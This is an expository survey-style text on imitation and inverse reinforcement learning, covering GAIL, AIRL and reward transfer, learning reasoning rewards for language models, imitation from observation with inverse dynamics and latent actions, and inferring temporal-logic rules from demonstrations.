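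In Ziebart's later version, maximum causal entropy, the agent maximises its total reward plus the entropy of its own choices. This version also works action by action, but it agrees with the path model here because the value of the shared road includes a bonus of ln 2 for the two options beyond it. It handles random environments correctly, whereas the 2008 method assumes that chance has little effect on behaviour. The adversarial methods below start from this version.

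### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, ask why one should recover a reward at all if the aim is only to imitate. They consider what happens when an algorithm infers a reward with no restriction on its form and then trains a policy on it. They prove that the resulting policy visits every combination of state and action exactly as often as the demonstrator does (with later visits discounted). Their method, GAIL, aims for this match directly. It trains a policy alongside a second network, the discriminator, which receives a state and an action and estimates the probability *D* that the pair came from the demonstrator and not from the learner. The training runs as follows:

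1. Run the current policy and record its pairs of state and action.
2. Train the discriminator to separate these from the demonstrator's pairs.
3. Give each of the learner's pairs a reward of −log(1 − *D*), improve the policy slightly by reinforcement learning, and return to step 1.

A pair with *D* = 0.9 gets a reward of 2.3, and one with *D* = 0.1 gets 0.1. The estimates used in step 3 are noisy, so Ho and Ermon limit how much the policy can change in one update.

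Unlike a clone, the learner practises in the states its own actions lead to, and it receives credit for what follows an action as well as for the action itself. On simulated locomotion tasks, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the demonstrator's performance. On the hardest, a three-dimensional humanoid, cloning never got above 60%, while GAIL matched the demonstrator with every dataset size tested. Cloning did better than GAIL with few demonstrations on a task in which an arm reaches for a target. GAIL's main drawback is that it needed about as much interaction with the environment as reinforcement learning on the true reward.

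GAIL computes a reward in step 3, but nobody can reuse it because it depends on the current learner. For each pair, the best possible discriminator outputs the demonstrator's frequency divided by the sum of the demonstrator's and the learner's frequencies. If the learner turns left too often, left turns earn less until it corrects the habit. When the learner matches the demonstrator, *D* is 0.5 for every pair, as Fu and colleagues point out, so every pair earns the same reward of 0.69. A new robot trained on this final discriminator would learn nothing about the task. The engineer is left with only a policy, which may fail in new surroundings for the same reasons as a clone.

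### How AIRL keeps a reward

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) so that the same contest leaves a usable reward behind. They give the discriminator a fixed form:

*D*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = exp *f*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) / (exp *f*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + π(*a* | *s*)),

where *s*′ is the next state and π is the learner's current policy. The program already knows π(*a* | *s*) and simply fills it in, so *f* is the only part the discriminator has to learn.

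The learner's reward is log *D* − log(1 − *D*), which simplifies to *f* − log π(*a* | *s*). The second term is a bonus for unlikely actions, and its average is the policy's entropy, so the learner is solving the maximum causal entropy problem with *f* as the reward. Fu and colleagues also show that, if the policy is optimal for the current *f*, training the discriminator follows the same gradient as before, observed minus expected.

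When the learner matches the demonstrator, *D* is 0.5 everywhere, as in GAIL. But here *D* is 0.5 only when exp *f* equals π(*a* | *s*), so *f* must be the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. This means *f* still contains information about the demonstrator even though *D* is constant.

Unfortunately, it may be the wrong kind of information. For the agent that takes the detour 9 times in 10, *f* is ln 0.9 ≈ −0.1 for going up from the start, ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3 for going right, and 0 for every later move, because only the first move involves a choice. An agent trained on this reward would reproduce the behaviour exactly. However, the reward penalises one move from one tile and gives no penalty for standing on red. *f* is the advantage, which is the value of an action minus the value of the state the agent takes it in. Both values depend on the layout of the grid, so Fu and colleagues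 call this reward "entangled" with the environment.

### Potential-based shaping

The entangled reward and the original one are related by what researchers call potential-based shaping. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, its potential, and add γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for every step, where γ is the discount factor. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which policy is optimal. To see why, add up the extra rewards along a trajectory:

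[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + γ²[γΦ(*s*₃) − Φ(*s*₂)] + …

The sum telescopes because the first bracket adds γΦ(*s*₁), the second subtracts it, and the same cancellation happens at every later state. After *T* steps, only γ*ᵀ*Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀) remains. The first term approaches zero over a long trajectory if γ is below 1. Without discounting, it is zero if every trajectory ends in a state with zero potential. The second term depends only on the starting state, which the agent cannot change. Every policy's total therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy does not change.

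On the grid, let the potential of each tile be its value to the agent, including the entropy bonus. The potential is 6.1 at the start, 7 on the tile above it and 9 on red. The shaped reward for going up from the start is −1 + 7 − 6.1 = −0.1, and for going right it is −1 − 4.2 + 9 − 6.1 = −2.3. These are the values of *f* found above. An observer could not distinguish the shaped reward from the original using any number of demonstrations on this grid.

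The two rewards can lead to different behaviour when the effects of actions change. Fu and colleagues give an example with three states, which can be pictured as a hallway and two rooms, A and B. The agent presses button *a* to enter room A or button *b* to enter room B, then must return to the hallway. The original reward is 1 for visiting A and −1 for visiting B. A shaped version gives 1 for pressing *a*, −1 for pressing *b*, and 0 inside the rooms. Under either reward, the agent goes back and forth between the hallway and room A. If the buttons were rewired so that *a* led to B and *b* led to A, an agent with the original reward would switch to *b*, while one with the shaped reward would keep pressing *a* and visit room B every time.

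### Why a state-only reward can transfer

Fu and colleagues' solution is to split *f* into two parts:

*f*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*) + γ*h*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*).

Here *g* depends only on the current state, and *h* is meant to absorb any shaping. After training, the engineer discards *h* and uses *g* as the reward in the new environment.

This works if no shaping can remain in *g*. Suppose the true reward *r* also depends only on the state, and *g* explains the behaviour equally well. The two can then differ only by shaping, so *g*(*s*) = *r*(*s*) + γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). Neither *g*(*s*) nor *r*(*s*) depends on the action, so Φ(*s*′) cannot depend on it. All the states the agent could reach from *s* in one step must therefore have the same potential. Link two states if the agent could reach both in one step from the same state. If chains of these links connect every state to every other, the potential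 is the same everywhere, and *g* equals *r* plus a constant. Fu and colleagues call this requirement on the environment the decomposability condition.

A chessboard shows what can go wrong without it. Suppose an agent must move to an adjacent square at every step. It can reach only black squares from white ones, and only white squares from black ones, so no chain of links connects the two colours. With no discounting, adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting 1 from that of every white square doesn't change the agent's behaviour, because the changes cancel over every two steps. *g* might therefore include them. If the agent later becomes able to stand still, it can stop on a black square and collect the extra 1 at every step. If it had been able to stand still during the demonstrations, the colours would have been linked and the problem would not have arisen.

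The proof that AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant has several other requirements:

- The true reward depends only on the state. A cost for effort, for example, would break this.
- The environment is deterministic. If chance picks the next state, the argument fixes only the average potential of the possible next states, and the individual potentials may differ.
- The demonstrator is optimal in the maximum-entropy sense, and training actually finds the best *f*.

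Even the leftover constant can matter if the agent controls how long an episode lasts. On the grid, adding 2 to the reward for every move would change it from −1 to +1, and the agent would do best to keep moving and never reach the goal.

### The transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues first tested AIRL on small random environments with 16 states and 4 actions. The state-only version recovered the true reward, which led to optimal behaviour even after they replaced the transition probabilities. A version whose reward could also depend on the action recovered a shaped reward, and optimising that reward in the new environment produced behaviour little better than acting at random.

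They then tried two harder simulated tasks. In the first, a point has to reach a goal in a maze, and the way round the wall moves from left to right after training. In the second, a four-legged "ant" learns to run, and then the experimenters shrink and disable its two front legs. The table gives the average scores Fu and colleagues report over five runs in the changed environment; higher is better.

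| What carries over to the changed environment | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---:|---:|
| The true reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |
| AIRL reward, state only | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| AIRL reward, state and action | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| Policy copied by GAIL | −29.9 | −58.8 |

In the maze, the inferred reward worked almost as well as the true one. The ant trained on the inferred reward turned to face the right way and crawled on its hind legs, a gait that appears in none of the demonstrations. However, it scored only about 40% as much as an ant trained on the true reward. The ant trained with GAIL did not move forward at all.

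Restricting the reward to depend only on the state lowers performance when conditions stay the same. On a simulated running task called Half-Cheetah, AIRL scored 1,840 with an unrestricted reward and 892 with a state-only one, while GAIL scored 1,643. An engineer therefore has to decide in advance whether the reward will need to transfer to new conditions. The demonstrators in all these tests were programs trained to maximise a known reward, and people probably fit the model less well.

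### Later work on transfer

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several other studies in which AIRL's rewards transferred poorly. They propose a different condition on the environment, based on the matrix **P** of probabilities that the demonstrator moves from each state to each other state. The rank of **P** minus the identity matrix must be exactly one less than the number of states. In effect, the demonstrator's policy must not have two or more separate regions in which it could get stuck. They prove that large random matrices almost always meet this condition, and conclude that the poor transfer comes from unstable reinforcement learning, not from AIRL itself. They therefore use PPO, which learns only from the current policy's experience, while inferring the reward, and SAC, which also reuses old experience, while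 training on that reward in the new environment. They report much better transfer with this combination.

The better results may well be real, but the rank condition looks too weak to explain them. A demonstrator that roams over the whole chessboard satisfies it, but the false bonus for black squares is still possible. *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2024 paper that uses the same rank condition, describes theoretical cases in which the decomposability condition holds but AIRL does not recover the reward up to a constant. So neither condition is a safe general test of whether a reward will transfer.

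A more promising approach is to observe behaviour driven by the same reward in more than one environment. According to *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a reward recovered from one expert's demonstrations can transfer to slightly different dynamics, and a reward recovered from two experts who share it can transfer to any dynamics if the experts acted under sufficiently different ones. In the example of the two rooms, seeing what the demonstrator does after the wires have been swapped would immediately show which reward they are pursuing. In practice, it is difficult to find two demonstrators who have the same reward.

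### Training language models

Reinforcement learning often works better than cloning by supervised fine-tuning for teaching a language model to reason, but it needs a reward, such as a program that checks answers. Two recent methods infer a reward from the demonstrations instead.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, start with questions and expert answers but no record of the experts' reasoning. Their method, RARO, trains a model as a policy that writes its reasoning and then an answer. The same model also acts as a critic, which compares the expert's answer with the policy's and either labels one as the expert's or declares a tie. The critic earns a reward for labelling correctly, and the policy earns one when the critic labels its answer as the expert's. The resulting gradient has the maximum-entropy form, with expert answers in place of observed features and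 the policy's answers in place of expected ones.

Cai and colleagues faced the same problem that GAIL has with a flat discriminator. Once the policy is good, a critic that judges one answer at a time does no better than chance, and its feedback becomes noise. They made training more stable by having the critic compare answers in pairs and allowing ties. They also trained the critic on stored old answers, much as Fu and colleagues trained AIRL's discriminator on samples from the previous 20 rounds. Without the stored answers, a small model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 41.3% to 35.4%.

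The table gives the main results as percentages. In the Countdown puzzle, the model has to combine four numbers to make 24. For poetry, the score is how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than an expert's.

| Task and model size | Fine-tuning | RARO | Reinforcement learning with an answer checker |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
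| Poetry, 7 billion | 5.9 | 25.0 | – |

On the puzzle, RARO did nearly as well as training with the answer checker. On the mathematics problems, it recovered a little over 60% of the checker's advantage over fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues intended the method for tasks like poetry, where no program can check the output, but the poetry result depends on another model's preferences.

The critic also remained useful after training. When the smallest model wrote 16 answers to each DeepMath problem and the critic picked one by knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 53.6%. But people can't read the critic's standards as they can the taxi drivers' road costs, and Cai and colleagues leave a more interpretable reward to future work.

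*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) uses demonstrations that include the reasoning. Its method, R-AIRL, trains a critic that can score each token (a word or piece of a word) of a solution. A critic that only had to separate expert text from the model's text could do so by style, so Fanconi and colleagues count the model's own solutions as good examples when the final answer agrees with the expert's, and use expert solutions with deliberately inserted errors as bad ones. This makes the expert's answer an answer key, so the method would be hard to apply to an essay, where two good answers rarely agree word for word.

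R-AIRL's critic is an ordinary classifier rather than AIRL's special discriminator, so Fu and colleagues' argument for transfer does not cover it. Fanconi and colleagues tested transfer directly by using the learned rewards to choose the best of 16 solutions. Rewards learned on one set of problems improved the choice on others in all 18 combinations they tried. Choosing among finished solutions is a less demanding test than training on the reward, because the model cannot learn to produce solutions that score well for the wrong reasons.

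The learned reward could also locate mistakes. Fanconi and colleagues inserted one error into a correct solution and looked for the sharpest drop in the reward. With the best of three models, the drop fell within one token of the error 66% of the time, compared with about 12% by chance. (Their headline figure of 86% allows a wider margin, for which chance alone gives 56%.)

As a training signal, the best version of R-AIRL beat fine-tuning in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised one model's accuracy to 85.8%, compared with 70.1% for fine-tuning. That version scored only the end of each solution. When the critic scored every token, which should give more detailed feedback, the same model reached only 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute such failures to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward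 noisier. In some runs the learned reward kept rising while accuracy did not, so the reward alone was not a reliable sign of progress.

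## Imitation when the actions were not recorded

A video of a car shows where the car goes, but not how far the driver turns the wheel or how hard they press each pedal. Without recorded actions, behaviour cloning has no labels, and the discriminators in GAIL and AIRL lack one of their inputs.

On the three-by-three grid, the missing actions are easy to infer, because an agent that is now one tile higher must have moved up. For a robot arm, the same change in position may require different motor commands depending on its speed and load, so the learner has to find out from experience which commands produce which movements.

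Video also raises problems of perception. Torabi and colleagues note in their survey that the demonstrator may have a different body from the learner and the camera may film from an unfamiliar angle. Their own methods, however, mostly address how to learn a policy once the states are known.

### Behavioural cloning from observation

In May 2018, Torabi and colleagues proposed behavioural cloning from observation (BCO), which infers the missing actions and then clones them. The inferences come from an inverse dynamics model, which takes two successive states and estimates the probability of each action that could have led from the first to the second. The method runs as follows:

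1. Before seeing any demonstration, the learner acts at random and records each state, the action it took and the state that followed.
2. The inverse dynamics model trains on this record with the same log loss as behaviour cloning.
3. The model receives each pair of successive states from the demonstrations, and its most probable action becomes the label for the first state in the pair.
4. The learner clones a policy from the demonstrated states and the inferred actions.
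5. Optionally, the learner runs this policy for a while, uses the new transitions to improve the inverse dynamics model, and returns to step 3.

The model uses only the part of the state that describes the learner's own body. For an arm that reaches for a target, it uses the position of the arm but not of the target. The same model can therefore be reused for other tasks with the same body, and the learner can explore at random somewhere safe before anyone gives a demonstration. The setting α determines the size of each extra round in step 5, as a fraction of the initial exploration. If α is zero, there is no loop, and the learner doesn't need to interact with the environment again after it receives the demonstrations.

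Torabi and colleagues tested BCO on four simulated tasks, using programs trained by reinforcement learning as demonstrators. They averaged the results over twenty runs.

| Task | Random actions used to train the model | Result for BCO without the loop |
|---|---:|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a moving cart) | 1,000 | Equal to the demonstrator, as were all the other methods |
| MountainCar (drive a car out of a valley) | 2,000 | Worse than the other methods |
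| Reacher (touch a target with a jointed arm) | 5,000 | Much better than GAIL with few demonstrations |
| Ant (run on four legs) | 500,000 | Almost as good as GAIL |

The other methods were ordinary cloning, GAIL and feature expectation matching, which assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features. All three had access to the demonstrator's actions, but GAIL and feature matching still needed at least 40 times as many interactions with the environment to equal BCO without the loop. At 20 actions per second, the exploration for Ant would take a physical robot about seven hours, and 40 times as much would take more than 11 days.

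The loop improved the policies but reduced this saving. With ten demonstrations on Ant, it required between 940,000 and 5 million further interactions, depending on α. Torabi and colleagues report that the total was still far below the totals for GAIL and feature matching.

### Matching transitions instead of actions

BCO ends in cloning, so it is subject to compounding error. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2019, first released in July 2018) describes an alternative called GAIfO. It works like GAIL, except that the discriminator receives two successive states instead of a state and an action. The learner finds by trial and error which of its own actions produce transitions like those in the demonstrations, so it needs no inverse dynamics model.

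Some earlier methods gave the discriminator one state at a time, which can fail badly. Torabi and colleagues' survey gives the example of two agents that move around a ring at the same speed, one clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Both visit every point equally often, so a discriminator given single states cannot distinguish them. Pairs of consecutive states show the direction of travel.

Torabi and colleagues tested GAIfO on simulated tasks and averaged the results over ten trials. When the states were short lists of numbers such as joint angles, GAIfO did about as well as GAIL, which was also given the demonstrator's actions. BCO did very well at balancing a double pendulum but poorly at swinging a pendulum upright, hopping and walking. Torabi and colleagues suggest that compounding error caused the poor results, since a walker that goes off course while learning to stand never gets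 as far as learning to walk.

In further tests, the learners had only images. A single image does not show how fast anything is moving, so the discriminator received three consecutive frames. GAIfO beat BCO by a large margin but fell short of the demonstrator. It did as well as an agent trained on the true reward from the same kind of images, so the shortfall may be due to the images rather than the missing actions.

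However, GAIfO must practise in the environment after it receives the demonstrations, and again for every new task. BCO without the loop is therefore preferable when practice needs to be limited and small errors do little harm.

### Actions with the same visible effect

Suppose the agent on the grid is in the bottom left corner and pushes against the edge. Whether it pushes left or down, it stays where it is. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an ideal inverse dynamics model would assign to each action:

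P(*a* | *s*, *s*′) is proportional to P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × P(*a* | *s*).

The first factor is 1 for both actions because each always leaves the agent in place. The answer therefore depends only on the second factor, which is how often each action occurred in the model's training data. After random exploration, the two actions are equally common, so the model gives each a probability of one half. It would do so even if the demonstrator always pushed down, and adding more state-only demonstrations would not correct the error.

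GAIfO has the same limitation. Torabi and colleagues note that several policies can produce the same transitions, but consider this acceptable because the imitator only needs to have the same effect on the environment. That is reasonable if the recorded states include everything that matters, but less so for a video of a hand holding an egg, where a safe grip and a slightly weak one may look identical until the egg falls.

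*Latent Actions from Factorized Transition Effects under Agent Ambiguity* (2026) separates two sources of ambiguity. The first is that different physical changes can look the same on screen, as with the egg. The second is that different actions can produce the same physical change when other influences differ. For example, a boat may hold its position with its engine off in still water or with its engine running against a current.

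### States that exploration never reaches

An inverse dynamics model can also fail because its training data don't cover the demonstrations. In MountainCar, the car must roll back and forth to build up enough momentum to climb out of the valley. Random pushes seldom make it move that fast, which may explain why BCO did badly there. The problem is far worse in the video game Minecraft. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, calculate that a player who is already facing a tree must attack it 60 times in a row to get one log. A random player who attacks half the time has a 1 in 2⁶⁰ chance of doing this, or about one in a billion billion.

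Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2020) found in *Augmented Behavioral Cloning from Observation* that BCO's loop can make the policy worse, although it should help because a partly trained policy reaches states that a random one does not. A weak policy's runs contain few examples of the rarer actions. An inverse dynamics model retrained on these runs stops predicting those actions, so the next policy never learns them. In mazes that ran from the top left to the bottom right, BCO's model stopped predicting "north" and "west" after two rounds, and the agent could no longer get around obstacles that required those moves.

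Monteiro and colleagues' method, Augmented BCO, retrains the model on a mixture of the original random data and the policy's successful runs. The proportions depend on how often the policy succeeds, so if it solves 30% of the mazes, successful runs make up about 30% of the mixture. They also added self-attention, which lets a network relate distant parts of an image to one another.

On the scale used here, a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrator scores 1. On five-by-five mazes, BCO scored −0.11 and Augmented BCO scored 0.96. On ten-by-ten mazes, they scored −0.42 and 0.86. Most of the gain came from the mixture. On the five-by-five mazes, the mixture without self-attention scored 0.72, while self-attention without the mixture scored −0.42. Some of the gap may be due to weak baselines, though, since ordinary cloning with the true actions also did worse than random on every size of maze.

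Augmented BCO also requires knowing which runs succeeded, and the demonstrations alone may not show this. It doesn't help with the Minecraft tree, because neither the random data nor the successful runs would include a log.

### Labelling internet video

Baker and colleagues avoided the exploration problem by paying people to play Minecraft while a program recorded their key presses and mouse movements. Human players reach most of the relevant situations without special effort. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this play predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy on held-out recordings. Baker and colleagues then used the model to label about 70,000 hours of online video with predicted actions, and cloned a policy from the labelled video.

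This policy could chop down trees and make simple items, but it made only 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. After further cloning on videos of the early game and then reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games, while human players did so in 12%. Reinforcement learning from scratch never learned to collect logs reliably.

The approach makes sense only if the inverse dynamics model needs far fewer labels than a clone would. In Minecraft, it needed about a hundredth as many. Morin, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning*, give two reasons:

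- *The inverse model is often simpler than the policy.* In a maze, the change in position reveals the action, and the same rule works everywhere. The policy has to encode the way out.
- *The inverse model is often less random.* On an open grid, a demonstrator heading for the opposite corner may choose between right and down by tossing a coin. A clone has to learn from these inconsistent labels, but an observer who sees the next state knows which way the coin fell.

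To connect the inverse model to a policy, let *v*(*s*′ | *s*) be the probability that the demonstrator's next state is *s*′, which a model can learn from unlabelled video. Let *h*(*a* | *s*, *s*′) be the inverse dynamics model. Together they define a policy:

π(*a* | *s*) = the sum over all *s*′ of *v*(*s*′ | *s*) × *h*(*a* | *s*, *s*′).

The learner predicts what the demonstrator would make happen next and picks an action that would bring it about. Morin and colleagues prove that, with unlimited video and sufficiently flexible models, this gives the same policy as labelling the video and cloning the labels. They also prove that if *v* is exact, the policy's average log loss is no further above its minimum than the inverse model's is above its own. A good inverse model then guarantees a good copy, at least in the states the demonstrator visits.

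Morin and colleagues tested the labelling method on 16 simple video games. It beat cloning by a wide margin in nine, and the gains in the others were small or absent. The advantage tended to be larger in games where the character moves only when the player moves it. Momentum, gravity or moving platforms make it harder to infer from a change in position which button the player pressed.

In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to office software. They trained an inverse dynamics model on recordings of computer use that included logs of each click and key press, then used it to extract 1.52 million steps from 39,000 YouTube tutorials. The table shows how well the model detected actions in 23 hours of held-out recordings.

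| Action | Real actions detected | Detections that were correct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scroll | 80% | 93% |
| Click | 76% | 88% |
| Type text | 64% | 89% |
| Drag | 52% | 78% |
| Press a key | 8% | 40% |

The model missed most key presses because they often leave little trace on the screen. The details of the actions it did infer were also unreliable. Reviewers checked 500 inferred actions from new tutorials and judged that only 66% would plausibly have produced what happened next on the screen.

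These imperfect labels were still useful. Lu and colleagues trained a small model on the extracted steps and then on clean human demonstrations. It completed 15.8% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of desktop computer use, compared with 9.3% for a model trained only on the clean demonstrations. With half the video data, the model completed 13.3%. GPT-5 had also written a short explanation of the intention behind each extracted step, so some of the gain may have come from these explanations rather than the inferred actions. *Watch and Learn* (2025) describes a similar inverse dynamics model, which infers the type of action, the screen position and any typed text from two consecutive screenshots.

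Robots that learn from videos of people face an additional problem because their hands differ from human hands. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) first turns a video of a person into a synthetic video of a robot doing the same thing. An inverse dynamics model trained on remote-controlled robots then infers the commands. Its estimates of the wrist position were less accurate than those from a reconstruction of the human hand, so the method corrects the wrist position and keeps only the model's finger commands.

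### Latent actions

All these inverse dynamics models learn from transitions with known actions, which for most video are scarce. Latent-action methods try to learn from the unlabelled video as well, by inventing a code for whatever changed between two frames. One such method, LAPO, has three stages:

1. An inverse model turns each pair of frames into a code, and a forward model tries to predict the second frame from the first frame and the code. The two models train together to make the prediction as accurate as possible. The code has limited capacity, so the inverse model cannot simply pass on the whole second frame.
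2. A policy learns to predict the code from the first frame alone. This is cloning, with codes in place of actions.
3. A small network learns to translate the policy's codes into real actions, using a few labelled examples.

On the grid, four codes would be enough, one for each direction. The first stage does not determine which code stands for "up", so the labels are needed to match each code to a direction.

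Naming the codes does not always recover the agent's actions. Suppose an observer sees an agent go up from its starting tile 90% of the time and right otherwise. The agent may have two reliable actions and choose the first 90% of the time. Or it may have two unreliable actions that each lead up 90% of the time, so its choice makes no difference. *Identifying Latent Actions and Dynamics from Offline Data via Demonstrator Diversity* (2026) proves that, in general, state-only data from a single demonstrator is not enough to distinguish such explanations. Here, a second agent that goes up only half the time would rule out the unreliable actions. The paper shows that, under further conditions, sufficiently varied demonstrators determine the actions up to their names, provided the learner knows which demonstrator produced which data. The names can then be recovered from a small number of labels.

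A more practical difficulty is that many changes in a video are unrelated to the demonstrator's actions. In *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025) analyse a simplified linear version of the method and connect it to principal component analysis, which summarises data by its directions of greatest variation. A code of limited capacity will therefore tend to capture the largest changes on the screen, whatever caused them. If a lorry drives past behind someone threading a needle, the best code for predicting the next frame may describe the lorry rather than the hands.

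In *Latent Action Learning Requires Supervision in the Presence of Distractors* (2025), Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues measured this effect on four simulated movement tasks with moving backgrounds, a shaking camera and changes in the agent's colour. LAPO did worse than a clone trained from scratch on the same few labels. An improved version predicts a compact summary of the next frame instead of every pixel and uses much larger codes. It did about twice as well as the original LAPO but only slightly better than the clone.

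Using the labels earlier helped most. Nikulin and colleagues had used them only in the last stage, and now also used them to train the codes in the first stage. With labels for about 2.5% of the data, this raised performance by a factor of 4.2 on average, to 44% of what cloning achieved with every action labelled. But when the unlabelled videos showed different simulated bodies from the one the policy had to control, even this version did no better than a clone trained from scratch on the labels. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to train robots on videos of people.

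Morin and colleagues also got better results by using the labels at an earlier stage. Their method, LAPO+, translates the inverse model's codes into actions, labels all the video with them and then clones a policy. It consistently beat LAPO on the 16 video games. Both methods were far better than cloning or ordinary labelling when labels were few, but tended to do worse than those two when labels were plentiful. These results probably differ from Nikulin and colleagues' because the games had no shaking camera or unrelated background video.

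Ordinary internet video is closer to the difficult case. *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It* (2026) reports that codes learned from first-person video tend to describe camera movement instead of physical changes in the scene. According to *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild* (2026), it is often unclear what should count as an action in such footage, and there is no consistent body for the model to learn about.

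Researchers are trying several remedies. *DreamX* (2026) reads its codes from the internal representations of a large video generator, which has learned from web-scale video how objects and scenes move. *ReLAP* (2026) trains codes in sequence, so they must remain useful when each prediction builds on the previous ones. *GeoLAM* (2026) learns its codes only from videos of people, then freezes the encoder while a policy trains on labelled robot demonstrations. Freezing it preserves what it learned from the videos, but prevents the robot's labels from correcting a code that describes the wrong thing.

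## Inferring rules and constraints from demonstrations

A reward function cannot completely rule out a behaviour, because a large enough gain elsewhere will outweigh any penalty. Under a specification, a trajectory either complies or doesn't, so no gain can make up for a violation.

A specification can also depend on the past, as with the robot that must dry off before recharging. An engineer who knows the task can express this rule as a reward by adding "wet" to the state. But an observer still inferring the task does not know which parts of the history matter, as Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) point out in *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*. The observer could add the entire history to the state, but the number of states would then grow exponentially with the length of the trajectory.

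Rules are also easier to combine than rewards. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues treat a rule as a reward of 1 for a trajectory that complies and 0 for one that does not. The reward for "A and B" is then the smaller of the two numbers, and the reward for "A or B" is the larger. An agent can get 1 for "A and B" only by satisfying both rules, whereas an agent that maximises a sum of ordinary rewards may break one of them. For example, suppose a robot gets 10 for recharging, but loses 8 if it recharges while wet and 1 for every move. If drying off first takes more than eight extra moves, the robot gets more reward by recharging wet.

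### Temporal logic

To write such rules precisely, researchers use linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977. It starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is on a red tile". It joins them with "and" (∧), "not" (¬) and "if … then" (⇒), and adds operators that refer to time:

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G ¬red | At every step, the robot is off the red tiles |
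| F yellow | At some step, the robot is on a yellow tile |
| ¬bowl U plate | The bowl stays off the table until the plate is on it |

G stands for "globally", F for "eventually" and U for "until". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use versions that look backwards: H ("at every step so far"), P ("at least once so far") and S ("since"). If yellow tiles are chargers, blue tiles are water and brown tiles are for drying, the drying rule is

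H((yellow ∧ P blue) ⇒ (¬blue S brown)).

Whenever the robot is on a charger and has previously been in water, it has visited a drying tile since it last left the water.

### Comparing demonstrations with random behaviour

Demonstrations can satisfy a rule that the demonstrator has never considered. For example, every trajectory on a grid satisfies "stay on the grid". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues therefore search a pool of candidate rules for one that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random behaviour would.

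Let *p* be the share of demonstrations that satisfy a rule, and *q* the probability that an agent choosing actions at random would satisfy it. The principle of maximum entropy, which also underlies one of the main methods for inferring rewards, then gives a model of the demonstrator. The model multiplies the random agent's probability for each trajectory by *p*/*q* if the trajectory satisfies the rule and by (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) if it does not. In this model, the demonstrator satisfies the rule with probability *p*, and nothing else is assumed about which trajectories they prefer.

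If all the candidates are equally plausible beforehand, the probability of a rule after *n* demonstrations is approximately proportional to

1[*p* ≥ *q*] × exp(*n* × *D*), where *D* = *p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The first factor is 1 if the demonstrator complies at least as often as the random agent, and 0 otherwise. Without it, a rule and its opposite would get the same score. *D* is the information gain, which measures how far the demonstrator's compliance rate is from the random agent's.

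If every demonstration complies, *p* is 1 and the score simplifies to (1/*q*)*ⁿ*. Suppose ten demonstrations all satisfy two rules, one that random behaviour meets 50% of the time and one that it meets 5% of the time. The 50% rule scores 2¹⁰ = 1,024, while the 5% rule scores 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, which makes it ten billion times as probable. The method also tolerates occasional mistakes in the demonstrations. If one of the ten broke the 5% rule, that rule would still score about 21 billion, far more than the 50% rule.

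One drawback is that the method always selects the strictest rule that fits the demonstrations. It would choose a rule that allowed only the ten recorded trajectories over every sensible candidate, so the researchers have to exclude such rules from consideration.

Random behaviour is also a rather weak standard of comparison. On the three-by-three grid where an agent takes a four-move detour around a red tile, four random moves from the same start avoid the red tile with probability 0.47 and the top row with probability 0.78. Ten demonstrations of the detour therefore make "never enter red" about 2,000 times as probable as a rule that allows everything. But they also make "never enter the top row" about 12 times as probable, although an agent heading for the goal has no reason to go there.

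### Searching the pool and combining the rules

Calculating *q* is the slow part, because it requires counting all the ways random actions could satisfy the rule. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues reduce the work by arranging the candidate rules according to which imply which others, then searching from the strictest towards the more permissive. They calculate *q* only when a rule fits more demonstrations than each of the stricter rules directly before it, because a stricter rule that fits just as many must score at least as well.

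In their experiment, the robot already had the rule "reach a charger and never touch lava". A person gave five demonstrations to teach it the drying rule. The pool contained 930 candidate rules, built from the four tile colours with a small grammar. The search took about 95 seconds, calculated *q* for only 172 of them and returned exactly the drying rule. Joining the two rules with "and" then gave the complete task.

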